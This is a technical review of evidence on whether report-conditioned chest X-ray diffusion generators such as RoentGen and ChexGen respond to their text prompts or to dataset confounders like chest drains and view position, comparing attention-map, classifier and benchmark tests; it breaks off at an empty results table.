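# Do Medical Image Generators Follow Their Text Prompts or Dataset Confounders? The Evidence and the Tests

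## How text-conditioned medical image generators work and where confounders enter

Text-conditioned medical image generators are models that produce a new medical scan from a written description. A report-conditioned generator learns to do this from scans paired with radiologists' reports. Given the phrase "left pneumothorax", it returns an X-ray with air around the left lung. Researchers build these models mainly because well-labelled medical images are scarce. *RoentGen* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the chest X-ray generator that later work uses as its baseline, and found that adding synthetic scans to a disease classifier's real training images improved the classifier by 5%. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) also covers generators for CT, MRI and eye scans, but nearly all the evidence on what such models learn comes from chest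 X-rays.

Scans that show a finding, meaning an abnormality that a radiologist names in a report, often show other things too. For example, a patient with a pneumothorax may already have a tube in the chest to drain the air. A generator trained on thousands of such scans may have learned what a pneumothorax looks like, or only what else tends to appear in scans whose reports mention pneumothorax. If it learned only what else tends to appear, a classifier trained on its synthetic scans could learn the same mistake.

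### One prompt, step by step

Most of these generators are latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Developers usually take Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model already trained on a vast number of captioned web images, and fine-tune it (continue its training) on X-rays.

The software first splits a prompt such as "small left pneumothorax" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary comes from everyday captions, so rare medical terms are split into several tokens. In *Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2024) report that "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) stays one token, while "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) becomes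 four. "Small" and "left" are ordinary words, but "pneumothorax" is very probably split. The software then adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to 77 tokens.

Next, the text encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the version behind RoentGen. Each vector can contain information only about its own token and the tokens before it, so "small" and "left" can affect the vector for the last piece of "pneumothorax", but not the reverse. The end marker, or end-of-string token, comes last, so its vector can summarise the whole phrase.

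On the image side, a separate network compresses each 512 × 512 training scan into a 64 × 64 grid of numbers, the latent $z$. Training then consists of spoiling this latent with random noise and teaching the model to identify the noise. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, write the spoiling step as

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

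Here $\varepsilon$ is the random noise, $t$ is a randomly chosen step between 1 and 1,000, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal that remains, which shrinks as $t$ grows. The model minimises the denoising loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $\tau(y)$ the vectors from the text encoder, $\varepsilon_\theta$ the denoising network's guess at the noise ($\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights), and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over scans, prompts, noise and steps. The double bars with the small 2s mean the sum of squared errors.

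This loss rewards any use of the text that helps predict the scan, whether or not it relates to disease. A word that predicts a drain lowers the loss just as a word that predicts a collapsed lung does. This is the basic way unwanted cues can get in, even when the code and training procedure have no faults.

The prompt reaches the image through cross-attention, a calculation that the denoising network repeats in many of its layers:

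$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ (the queries) has one row for each position in the image grid. $K$ (the keys) and $V$ (the values) each have one row for each token. The network computes all three by multiplying the image features or the token vectors by matrices learned in training. The product $QK^{T}$, where $T$ swaps rows and columns, scores how well each image position matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a row, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each position then receives the weighted sum of the token values. Collecting one token's weights at every position and averaging them over layers and steps gives a cross-attention map, which shows how strongly each image region used that token. For "cardiomegaly", Dombrowski and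 colleagues average the maps of all four fragments.

To make a new scan, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, over 75 steps in RoentGen's case. At each step it makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them by a rule called classifier-free guidance:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}}+w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{cond}}-\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

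In this formula, $\varepsilon_{\text{cond}}$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}}$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is the guidance weight. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w=1$ the model uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Increasing $w$ gives cleaner but less varied images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this method, which trains one network to make both predictions by deleting the prompt at random from some training examples. The paper defines $w$ differently, so its values are one less than those used here.

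RoentGen, Dombrowski and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues all use a weight of 4, which multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by four. If the word "pneumothorax" predicts both a collapsed lung and a drain, the rule cannot strengthen one without the other. Dombrowski and colleagues could worsen this problem by deleting the prompt only for scans labelled "No Finding", which they do for 30% of those scans. Their unprompted prediction therefore leans towards a healthy chest, and the difference from it should include whatever else distinguishes sick patients' scans. After the last step, a decoder network expands the 64 × 64 latent into a full-size X-ray.

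Chambon and colleagues got their most realistic images by training the text encoder along with the denoising network. Ji and colleagues used a different text encoder and kept it frozen (unchanged during training). Their model accepts prompts of up to 120 tokens and uses a transformer for denoising.

### What the training text contains and leaves out

The main source of training pairs is MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. The database holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients, all from one Boston hospital. Every patient had at least one chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016.

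A radiology report has a "findings" section, which describes what the image shows, and an "impression", a short summary for the doctors who will act on it. Chambon and colleagues trained on the impressions because the 77-token limit excludes 14% of them but would exclude 40% of findings sections. The impressions in their larger training set average 142 characters, or about 32 tokens. Whole reports averaged 642 characters in a sample that Johnson and colleagues checked by hand.

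The prompt is a summary of a summary, so it omits much of what the image shows. Radiologists have little reason to mention a marker at the edge of the film in an impression, and the view position is in the image file's metadata whether or not they write it down. A feature that the report doesn't mention could be either present or absent. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* explains that the MIMIC-CXR label files use one code for a feature reported as absent and a blank for a feature that is never mentioned. The generator still has to draw every part of the picture. Where the prompt leaves something out, the generator can best minimize its loss by filling in what usually accompanies the words it was given.

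A report can also describe things that its image doesn't show, such as a change since last week, because radiologists see the patient's earlier scans and a note on the medical background while they write. *MS-CXR* (Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) is a subset of MIMIC-CXR in which radiologists matched phrases to boxes drawn around the abnormality. Researchers use it to test whether a model can locate what a phrase describes, a task called phrase grounding. It excludes phrases whose finding was not visible in the image, phrases that expressed high uncertainty, and phrases that depended on earlier scans. The 1,162 remaining phrase-and-box pairs cover eight findings, from 46 pairs for edema (fluid in the lungs) to 333 for cardiomegaly, with 245 for pneumothorax. The benchmark text is therefore much cleaner than the impressions on which the generators train.

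### Where unwanted cues enter

A co-occurring feature is anything visible that tends to appear with a finding but isn't part of it. Treatment devices are the standard example. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues point out in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* (2023) that datasets for detecting pneumothorax often include many patients who already have a chest tube. A model may learn the tube instead of the disease, and would then fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Han and colleagues call the tube a "confounder", and most of this literature uses the word in the same loose way, for a co-occurring feature that a model uses in place of the finding. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things.

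View position is less obvious to a layperson and probably more pervasive. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam passes from back to front, giving a posterior-anterior (PA) view. A patient too ill to stand gets an anterior-posterior (AP) view, with the beam passing from front to back, often in bed from a portable machine. The view alone therefore carries information about how sick someone is. The AP view also makes the heart look larger. In MIMIC-CXR, about 66% of the images come from standard PA-and-lateral examinations and 33% from portable AP ones.

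In the training sets of Chambon and colleagues, some findings are more common when all views are included than in PA views alone. Support devices such as tubes and pacemakers have a positive label in 8% of the PA-only set but 19% of the set with all views. Edema rises from 10% to 17%, while pneumothorax barely differs, at 3.7% and 4.2%. Training only on PA views, as Chambon and colleagues did for most of their models, therefore removes some of the confounding for some findings. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the AP views because MS-CXR contains them, so any comparison between the two groups' results has to account for this difference.

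Laterality markers are metal letters that show the patient's left or right side. They carry no information about disease, but their style and placement differ between hospitals, so a model can use them to identify where a scan came from.

Hospital of origin can be a confounder when sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals. MIMIC-CXR limits this problem because it comes from a single hospital, but Johnson and colleagues found that some of its images contain text naming the ward, such as "MICU" for medical intensive care unit. The problem returns in larger collections that combine sources. Ji and colleagues pooled about 960,000 image-text pairs from eight public datasets, including one devoted to COVID-19 and another to tube placement. A prompt that mentions COVID-19 may therefore reproduce the look of the COVID-19 dataset's scans as much as the signs of the disease. Their last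 training stage uses only MIMIC-CXR scans, which may weaken this link between the prompt and the dataset.

### Shortcut learning in classifiers

Researchers first documented the harm from confounders in classifiers, which label scans rather than generate them. They call it shortcut learning when a model gets the right answers on its training data by using features that have nothing to do with the disease.

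DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups were then publishing. Their dataset, assembled in the usual way, combined 112,120 COVID-negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any systematic difference between the two sets therefore perfectly predicted the label. The detector did well on held-out scans from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on scans from Spain. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when they counted as positive only the Spanish scans in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

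They then looked for the cues. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, highlighted the lungs in some scans, but also laterality markers, image edges and shoulders. To test such cues, they edited the images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan lowered the detector's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive scan and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative scan up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive scans, raised the log odds by 6.57. These results are for individual images, but they are stronger evidence than the maps because they come from changing the cue itself.

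Testing a detector on scans from a new hospital does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the view position in scans from other hospitals too, so a detector that relies on either could still pass an external test. They concluded that only a minority of their detector's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

### From labelling images to drawing them

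The same study gave an early hint that image generators can reproduce confounders. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks to redraw COVID-negative scans as positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed laterality markers and altered the brightness of the image borders.

A classifier that relies on a marker or a drain is making a mistake, because the label should depend on the disease. A generator, however, is trained to produce scans as they occur with a given report, so if a quarter of the patients with a certain report have a drain, a quarter of the generated scans should have one too. A drain in a generated image is therefore not proof of failure. The generator fails if it shows a drain instead of the collapsed lung, if it produces drains much more often than they occur in real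 patients, or if it also adds a drain when asked for the same chest with only the pneumothorax added. A generator could pass any one of these tests and fail another, which is partly why researchers studying similar models have reached different conclusions.

There are three views on whether these generators follow their prompts. Dombrowski and colleagues compared trainable with frozen text encoders, and hold that generators fine-tuned in the usual way have no semantic understanding of their prompts and draw from confounders instead. Chambon and colleagues hold that the text does steer the image, and that a prompt can control whether a finding appears, how large it is and which side it is on. The third view is that a model learns the real signs of a finding together with the devices and other features that accompany it. Han and colleagues' work on a generator that takes no text lends support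 to this view.

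## The view that fine-tuned generators miss the meaning of their prompts

Dombrowski and colleagues take the most sceptical view of report-conditioned generators, arguing that they have "no semantic understanding" of their prompts and draw on confounders instead. Their experiments started the debate, but they tested a rebuilt training recipe from 2022 rather than current models. Some newer generators, such as the one from Ji and colleagues, already avoid the criticised step.

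Their test checks where in a scan the model uses the name of a disease. If the model has learned what a pneumothorax looks like, the word "pneumothorax" should have the most influence where the air is. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the MS-CXR boxes, argues for testing location because a model that relies on chest tubes can still label whole images well but is less likely to get the location right.

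### Two versions of one generator

Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on 162,651 MIMIC-CXR images and their impressions, leaving out the MS-CXR scans and a further subset for testing. In one version they trained the text encoder together with the denoising network, as Chambon and colleagues had done for RoentGen. In the other they froze the text encoder and trained only the denoising network. They trained the first version for 60,000 steps and the frozen one for 30,000, because the frozen one did better with fewer. They trained each version several times and also tested Stable Diffusion v2 without fine-tuning.

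The trainable version follows the RoentGen recipe, but it isn't RoentGen. Chambon and colleagues started from an older release, Stable Diffusion v1.4.

For the test, the team ran real MS-CXR scans and their phrases through each model and took the disease word's map from all 16 cross-attention layers. They identified disease words using a short list of keywords, such as "cardiomegaly" or "cardiac" for an enlarged heart. If a phrase contained none of these, they averaged the maps of all its words. They chose not to pick the best layers or words afterwards, although this would have helped their own model. In the frozen version, for example, the word "enlarged" located enlarged hearts much better than the listed keywords did.

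They then scored each map against the radiologists' boxes in three ways.

**AUC-ROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the box has a higher map value than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. A score of 50% means the map is no better than chance, and a score below 50% means the map tends to be brighter outside the box.

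**Top-1** is the share of cases in which the highest point of the map falls inside the box. The chance that a random point lands in the box equals the box's share of the image area, so large findings are easier to hit. The score is also fragile, since one stray bright pixel in a corner can turn a hit into a miss.

**Contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR)** measures how far apart the map values inside and outside the box are, relative to how much they vary:

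$$\text{CNR}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\bar A}}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_{\bar A}^2}}$$

Here $A$ is the area inside the box, $\bar A$ is the area outside it, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map values in an area. Suppose the map averages 0.30 inside the box and 0.20 outside, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.0064+0.0036}=0.10$, so the CNR is $0.10/0.10=1$. If the two means are swapped, the CNR is −1.

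The 2022 paper that introduced MS-CXR uses the absolute value of this ratio, which would give 1 in both cases, so a map that highlighted everything except the disease could score well. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the minus sign. *Pay Attention* (Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, compared both formulas on a single training run. Taking the absolute value raised the trainable model's average from 0.075 to 0.386, but the frozen model's only from 0.942 to 0.944.

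### Where the maps pointed

The table gives Dombrowski and colleagues' results for each finding, with the trainable model first and the frozen model second. AUC-ROC and Top-1 are percentages.

| Finding | Phrase-box pairs | AUC-ROC | Top-1 | CNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 61 | 45 / 86 | 2 / 80 | −0.15 / 1.25 |
| Cardiomegaly | 333 | 45 / 73 | 2 / 40 | −0.16 / 0.67 |
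| Consolidation | 117 | 53 / 86 | 14 / 48 | 0.05 / 1.22 |
| Edema | 46 | 54 / 89 | 29 / 70 | 0.09 / 1.36 |
| Lung opacity | 82 | 53 / 83 | 7 / 38 | 0.05 / 1.06 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 96 | 40 / 83 | 3 / 66 | −0.27 / 1.05 |
| Pneumonia | 182 | 49 / 85 | 3 / 59 | −0.05 / 1.16 |
| Pneumothorax | 245 | 81 / 74 | 27 / 20 | 0.97 / 0.68 |
| Average | 1,162 | 54 / 79 | 10 / 45 | 0.133 / 0.920 |

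The untuned model, which was built for web images, averaged 60.6 for AUC-ROC, 5.7% for Top-1 and 0.321 for CNR. By two of these three measures, fine-tuning it on chest X-rays for 60,000 steps with a trainable encoder weakened the link between a disease's name and its location in the scan.

AUC-ROC and CNR provide nearly the same evidence. If the map values inside and outside the box were both normally distributed, the AUC-ROC would equal $\Phi(\text{CNR})$, the share of a standard normal distribution below the CNR. The three average CNRs would then give AUC-ROCs of about 55, 63 and 82, close to the reported 54, 61 and 79.

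The averages also overstate the trainable model's performance. They weight each finding by its number of pairs, and pneumothorax, the model's one good result, supplies more than a fifth of them. Without pneumothorax, its average CNR falls to about −0.09 and its AUC-ROC to about 47, slightly worse than chance. The failure is clearest for cardiomegaly. An enlarged heart fills much of the image, so even a random point would land in the box far more often than the model's 2%.

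The frozen model, by contrast, came close to systems designed to match phrases to image regions. The best of those in the comparison, BioViL-L, averaged 1.142 with every finding counted equally. Averaged the same way, the frozen model scores about 1.06, and it beat BioViL-L on atelectasis and edema.

Dombrowski and colleagues also tried to repair the trainable model by freezing its encoder and training for another 10,000 steps. Its AUC-ROC stayed at 52, so a short period of training with the encoder frozen did not repair it.

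### The pneumothorax exception

For pneumothorax, the trainable model scored higher than the frozen one on all three measures. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that this "might be related to random artefacts" because the results varied so much between training runs. Top-1 averaged 27% with a standard deviation of 26.5 points, so it is very weak evidence. The AUC-ROC is harder to dismiss because it averaged 81, well above chance, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

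The model might have learned what a pneumothorax is, but two other explanations would credit it with less understanding. One is that pneumothoraces tend to be in the same place. The word "apical", meaning at the top of the lung, occurs 119 times in the 245 phrases, so a map that always favoured the upper chest would do fairly well. The untuned model, which had no training on this task, reached 71.

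The other explanation is that the map followed the chest drain, which could also score well because doctors place the drain in the same pocket of air that the radiologist's box surrounds. A supplementary test by Dombrowski and colleagues, which used the original MIMIC-CXR impressions as prompts, shows a hint of this overlap. In the untuned model, "catheter" was among the three words whose maps best matched the pneumothorax boxes. So for pneumothorax, the one case where the trainable model did well, the MS-CXR boxes can't separate the disease from its best-known confounder.

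### Better images from the model with worse maps

The trainable model produced the more realistic images. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of real and generated images. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike. Dombrowski and colleagues report an FID of 61.9 for the trainable model and 75.5 for the frozen one. A version that uses features from a network trained on chest X-rays gives 7.7 and 10.1, respectively. Chambon and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own models, with an FID of 54.9 when they trained the text encoder as well as the denoising network and 85.5 when they trained only the denoising network.

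This trade-off is a major reason to take the sceptical view seriously. FID compares whole sets of images and does not check whether each image matches its prompt. A developer who chose between these two models by FID would pick the one whose disease words had lost their link to the disease.

It is unclear how general the trade-off is. *Unveiling the Interplay Between Interpretability and Generative Performance in Medical Diffusion Models*, an abstract that appears to describe the same experiments, concludes instead that freezing the encoder helps "without compromising on quality". The mix of view positions also affects FID. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained a frozen model on PA views alone, its FID was 48.0, lower than that of either main model. Its maps were only slightly worse, with an average AUC-ROC of 76.9.

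### A control on everyday photographs

Fine-tuning itself, rather than the X-rays, might have caused the poor maps. To check, Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs. They then tested whether the maps for words such as "bird" matched the objects' outlines.

| Text encoder | Training steps | AUC-ROC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
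| Untuned | 0 | 91.8 | 26.1 |
| Trainable | 10,000 | 79.0 | 29.5 |
| Trainable | 150,000 | 90.1 | 25.0 |
| Frozen | 10,000 | 91.3 | 25.8 |
| Frozen | 150,000 | 91.5 | 19.4 |

With a trainable text encoder, both the maps and the images got worse at first and then recovered, so training the encoder doesn't have to destroy the link between a word and its place in the picture. The frozen encoder did better throughout and also had a better FID, so on photographs there was no trade-off between the maps and image quality.

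The number of examples processed makes it less likely that the X-ray model simply needed more training. The photograph model had recovered after 2.4 million examples, at 16 per step, while the X-ray model had not recovered after about 15 million, at 256 per step. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to the distance between X-rays and the base model's original training data, together with the difficulty of learning new text and image representations at the same time. The control fits that explanation, but photographs and X-rays differ in so many ways that it can't show which difference matters.

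### Simpler prompts did not fix it

Radiologists describe the same thing in many ways, and this variety might be why the trainable encoder fails. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this idea by training models on three kinds of text, from most to least varied: the radiologists' own impressions, impressions sampled from 100 that ChatGPT wrote for each disease, and the bare name of the disease. They tested all the models on MS-CXR phrases that contain the disease's name.

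The trainable model's CNR rose as the text became simpler, from 0.15 with real impressions to 0.22 with ChatGPT's and 0.29 with bare names. The frozen model scored 0.95, 0.42 and 0.80, respectively. These results don't consistently support the team's conclusion that more varied prompts give more interpretable models. The trainable model shows the opposite trend, and the frozen model did worst with ChatGPT's impressions, which were intermediate in complexity. The trainable model's gains are also small, given that its average CNR had a standard deviation of 0.12 between trainings.

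The experiment is more useful for ruling out complicated reports as the main cause. When the prompts were bare disease names, with no complicated language to misread, the trainable model's maps still mostly missed the disease.

### From poor maps to "no understanding"

The argument from these results to the conclusion has several steps, which Dombrowski and colleagues do not set out separately:

1. The cross-attention map of a disease word shows where the model uses that word.
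2. A model that understands the word uses it mainly where the finding is.
3. In the trainable model, the maps of disease words mostly miss the finding.
4. Therefore, the trainable model does not understand the words.
5. Its images are realistic anyway, so it must be drawing them from confounders.

The measurement in step 3 is reliable. The gap between the two models is large, exists for seven of the eight findings, and appeared again when the team repeated the training.

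Step 1 is much less secure. A disease word's map covers only that word's tokens, but the meaning of a phrase can also reach the image through other tokens. Training the encoder might have moved the information to those tokens, and the end-of-string token did locate most findings reasonably well in the trainable model. If the information moved, step 4 can be false even if step 3 is true.

A map can score well in step 2 merely by highlighting lung tissue, because most of the findings lie inside the lungs. This problem affects the frozen model more. In a word-by-word comparison by Dombrowski and colleagues, the frozen model's map for "lung" matched the consolidation boxes with a CNR of 1.41, while its map for "consolidation" scored 1.34. For lung opacity, "lung" scored 1.33 and "opacity" 1.00. The frozen model's success is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

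Later work by another team shows how much the conclusion depends on the standard used. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray generator with a frozen text encoder. Its attention spread over unrelated parts of the image, and shortening the prompts to a location and a disease did not help. Its contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) averaged 0.93 overall and was −0.07 for pneumothorax. They conclude that the model "has not learned to align" report text with the matching areas of the scan.

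That supports the sceptical view, but it also raises a problem for the proposed fix. Dombrowski and colleagues took a similar score, about 1.06 with the same equal weighting, as a sign that their frozen model had learned to locate diseases. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Vilouras and colleagues used selected layers and removed weak background values from the maps. Still, the two teams interpreted similar scores in opposite ways, and neither had an agreed threshold for what score would show understanding.

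Vilouras and colleagues then retrained only the vectors for location words, such as "left lung", on 6,480 scans and left the rest of the model unchanged. The average CNR rose to 1.37, and the pneumothorax score to 1.38. So a poor map doesn't prove that the denoising network lacks the visual knowledge to produce a better one. But the training pushed the maps towards the region named in the prompt, so the improvement may reflect knowledge of anatomy more than of disease.

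Step 4 also needs an explanation for why a pretrained classifier scored the two models' images almost equally for the findings in their prompts. Dombrowski and colleagues reply that artefacts in generated images can mislead such classifiers. This is a fair reason to distrust the classifier, but it is not evidence that the images are wrong.

### No confounder was tested

Step 5 is the weakest because Dombrowski and colleagues inferred the confounders from the failure to locate the disease and never varied a particular confounder. They did not count drains in the generated images, compare AP with PA prompts, or remove scans with pacemakers from the training data. The word "confounders" appears once in the paper, in the introduction.

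The observations that come closest to direct evidence for this view still fall short. In the example maps, the trainable model linked disease words to ribs, spine and other bones, but every patient has ribs and a spine, so their presence can't distinguish scans that show a disease from those that don't. Dombrowski and colleagues also mention that the untuned model's attention often falls on medical equipment and text labels, which are plausible confounders. However, this doesn't describe the fine-tuned model, and they offer it only as a possible explanation for some of the untuned model's better scores.

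The third observation comes from a supplementary analysis of how often words and diseases co-occur. Dombrowski and colleagues suspected that a word would locate a disease better if it appeared more often in reports of that disease, but they found no visible correlation. This isn't evidence against visual confounders, because reports often don't mention them, but it means the paper has no positive result on confounding of any kind.

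Poor maps would be expected equally from a model that draws a drain in place of a collapsed lung and from one that draws the collapsed lung correctly but carries the instruction in a different token. DeGrave and colleagues identified their COVID-19 detector's cues by editing them directly. The equivalent test for a generator would be to keep the word "pneumothorax" in the prompt, vary whether the prompt mentions a drain, and see whether the collapsed lung remains when the drain is gone.

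## The view that the text does steer the image

Chambon and colleagues disagree with the sceptics, and they base their view on finished images, not attention maps. If a prompt for pneumothorax reliably produces a scan that radiologists and classifiers recognise as pneumothorax, the word is having the right effect, whatever its attention map shows. Newer generators do better than RoentGen on similar tests, and it is now hard to argue that the prompt has little effect on the image. It is less clear whether these models respond to a prompt's meaning or only to its wording.

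### How RoentGen's developers tested it

RoentGen later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, but the results below come from the 2022 preprint. In the main test, Chambon and colleagues generated one image for each of 5,000 impressions held out of training. They ran a pretrained classifier on the images and compared its predictions with disease labels that a program had extracted from the same impressions. The AUC-ROC here measures how well the classifier separates images whose impressions report a finding from images whose impressions do not.

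Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning averaged 0.50, which is chance, on the five findings that the classifier recognises best in real scans. The paper's best model averaged 0.81 on the same findings, and real scans averaged 0.82. By this classifier's measure, that model's images matched the impressions about as well as the real scans did.

One result is a reason for caution about this test. A model that Chambon and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps scored 0.84, higher than real scans, although models trained this briefly made frequent errors. The researchers suggest that such a model draws each disease in an exaggerated form that is easy to classify, and that it could make the same mistakes as the labelling program about whether a report says a finding is present or absent. If both react to keywords, they would agree despite those mistakes.

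Training the text encoder added little on the classifier test, since training only the denoising network already scored 0.80. Other tests showed a larger benefit. In one, the researchers had a report-writing model describe the generated images, then compared its reports with the original impressions. On RadGraph, which scores whether two reports contain the same clinical facts, the model with a trainable encoder scored 18.9 and the one with a frozen encoder 13.5, compared with 22.5 for real scans. In another test, they used generated images to search for real scans with the same abnormality. The top five results were correct 46% of the time with the trainable encoder and 40% with the frozen one, compared with 55% when the search started from a real scan.

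These results support the opposite conclusion from the attention maps, but they don't show that the encoder has to be trainable. Chambon and colleagues also tried a frozen encoder that other researchers had trained on biomedical terms, and it scored 19.0 on RadGraph. Training the encoder on medical vocabulary beforehand may matter more than training it during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also weakened some of the encoder's original abilities. When Chambon and colleagues tested how well the encoder alone groups reports of the same abnormality, the average score fell from 40.5 to 30.2 in their best model. The score for pneumothorax barely changed, from 48.6 to 48.4, and a higher learning rate raised it to 59.8. Pneumothorax is also the only finding that the trainable model of Dombrowski and colleagues located well. The two teams started from different versions of Stable Diffusion, so this could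 be a coincidence, but it would make sense if training had preserved the encoder's representation of pneumothorax while degrading others.

Two radiologists then rated how well 107 generated images matched their prompts, from −2 for no match to 2 for a perfect match. A zero meant that the image showed the most important finding but not everything else. Their average ratings were 0.41 and 0.29, slightly above zero, but the standard deviations were about 1.4, so many images scored much higher or lower.

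The evidence on finer control is weaker. Chambon and colleagues used prompts to add or remove a pleural effusion, change its size and move it to the other side, but they picked each of these images by hand from four attempts. The examples show that RoentGen can follow such instructions, but not how often it does.

### Near-equal scores from the sceptics' own models

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Dombrowski and colleagues, who also ran a pretrained classifier on their generated images. For each finding, they measured how well the classifier's score separated generated images of that finding from generated images of healthy chests. The table gives the AUC-ROC as a percentage.

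| Finding | Real scans | Trainable encoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 83.0 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Cardiomegaly | 85.5 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Consolidation | 87.7 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Edema | 91.4 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Lung opacity | 80.2 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| Pleural effusion | 88.7 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Pneumonia | 75.6 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Pneumothorax | 84.4 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Average | 84.6 | 77.3 | 77.1 |

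The two models' attention maps differed by 25 points on average, but their images differed by 0.2. The contrast was most striking for cardiomegaly, where the trainable model's maps failed most clearly, yet the classifier recognised enlarged hearts almost equally well in both models' images.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that one model draws the named disease and the other draws confounders. If the claim is right, the classifier must give confounders and real signs of disease nearly the same scores. That could happen if the classifier itself relies on drains and view positions, but then its scores don't show that the frozen model draws diseases either. A simpler explanation is that both models turn disease names into about equally recognisable images, and that the trainable model's maps don't capture how the text affects the image.

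Dombrowski and colleagues interpret the table differently, concluding that good maps predict good images. They point out that the trainable model did better only on pneumothorax and edema, which were also the findings where its maps showed some sign of working. Across all eight findings, the gap between the two models' contrast-to-noise ratios correlates strongly with the gap between their classifier scores (about 0.86). But the correlation falls to about 0.1 without pneumothorax, so the argument depends on a single finding whose maps varied greatly between training runs.

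The classifier scores are also limited by the comparison with healthy chests, apart from the general doubts about using classifiers to judge images. Anything that makes a patient look ill, including a bedside view or a monitoring wire, can raise the score. The scores therefore show that the prompt changes the image in a way associated with disease, but not that the disease itself is there.

### Newer generators

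Ji and colleagues built their generator, ChexGen, with a frozen encoder, so the criticism of trainable encoders doesn't apply to it. They prompted it with 3,500 impressions from outside its training data and ran a classifier on each generated image and on the real scan that the impression described. The disease scores for the generated images and the real scans had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.45 for RoentGen and 0.21 for another generator, MINIM-CXR. Even a perfect generator would not reach a correlation of 1, because an impression leaves out much of what its scan shows, but the highest possible correlation is unclear.

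Two radiologists, both co-authors, also rated the images from 150 prompts without knowing which model had made them. On a scale from −2 to 2, one gave ChexGen an average of 1.41 and RoentGen 0.73, while the other gave them 0.49 and −0.14. Both rated ChexGen higher by about the same amount, but their average scores for the same ChexGen images differed by about 0.9 points, so the ranking is much more reliable than the absolute scores.

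Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CheXGenBench*, compared eleven generators and scored realism separately from agreement with the prompt. They trained nine of them on the same 237,388 MIMIC-CXR scans and used two existing X-ray generators, RadEdit and LLM-CXR, as published. For realism they computed FID with features from RadDINO, a network trained on 838,000 X-rays, so their values are not comparable with the FIDs in earlier sections. For agreement they used BioViL-T, a model that converts both X-rays and report text into vectors:

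$$\text{alignment}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the image vector and $v$ is the prompt vector. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Dutt and colleagues also tested whether the images are useful for training. They trained a new classifier only on 20,000 images from one generator, then tested how well it detected 14 conditions in real scans. The last column below shows the results. *JustLLMGRPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists these results next to its own.

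| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Alignment | AUC-ROC of a classifier trained on its images |
|---|---|---|---|
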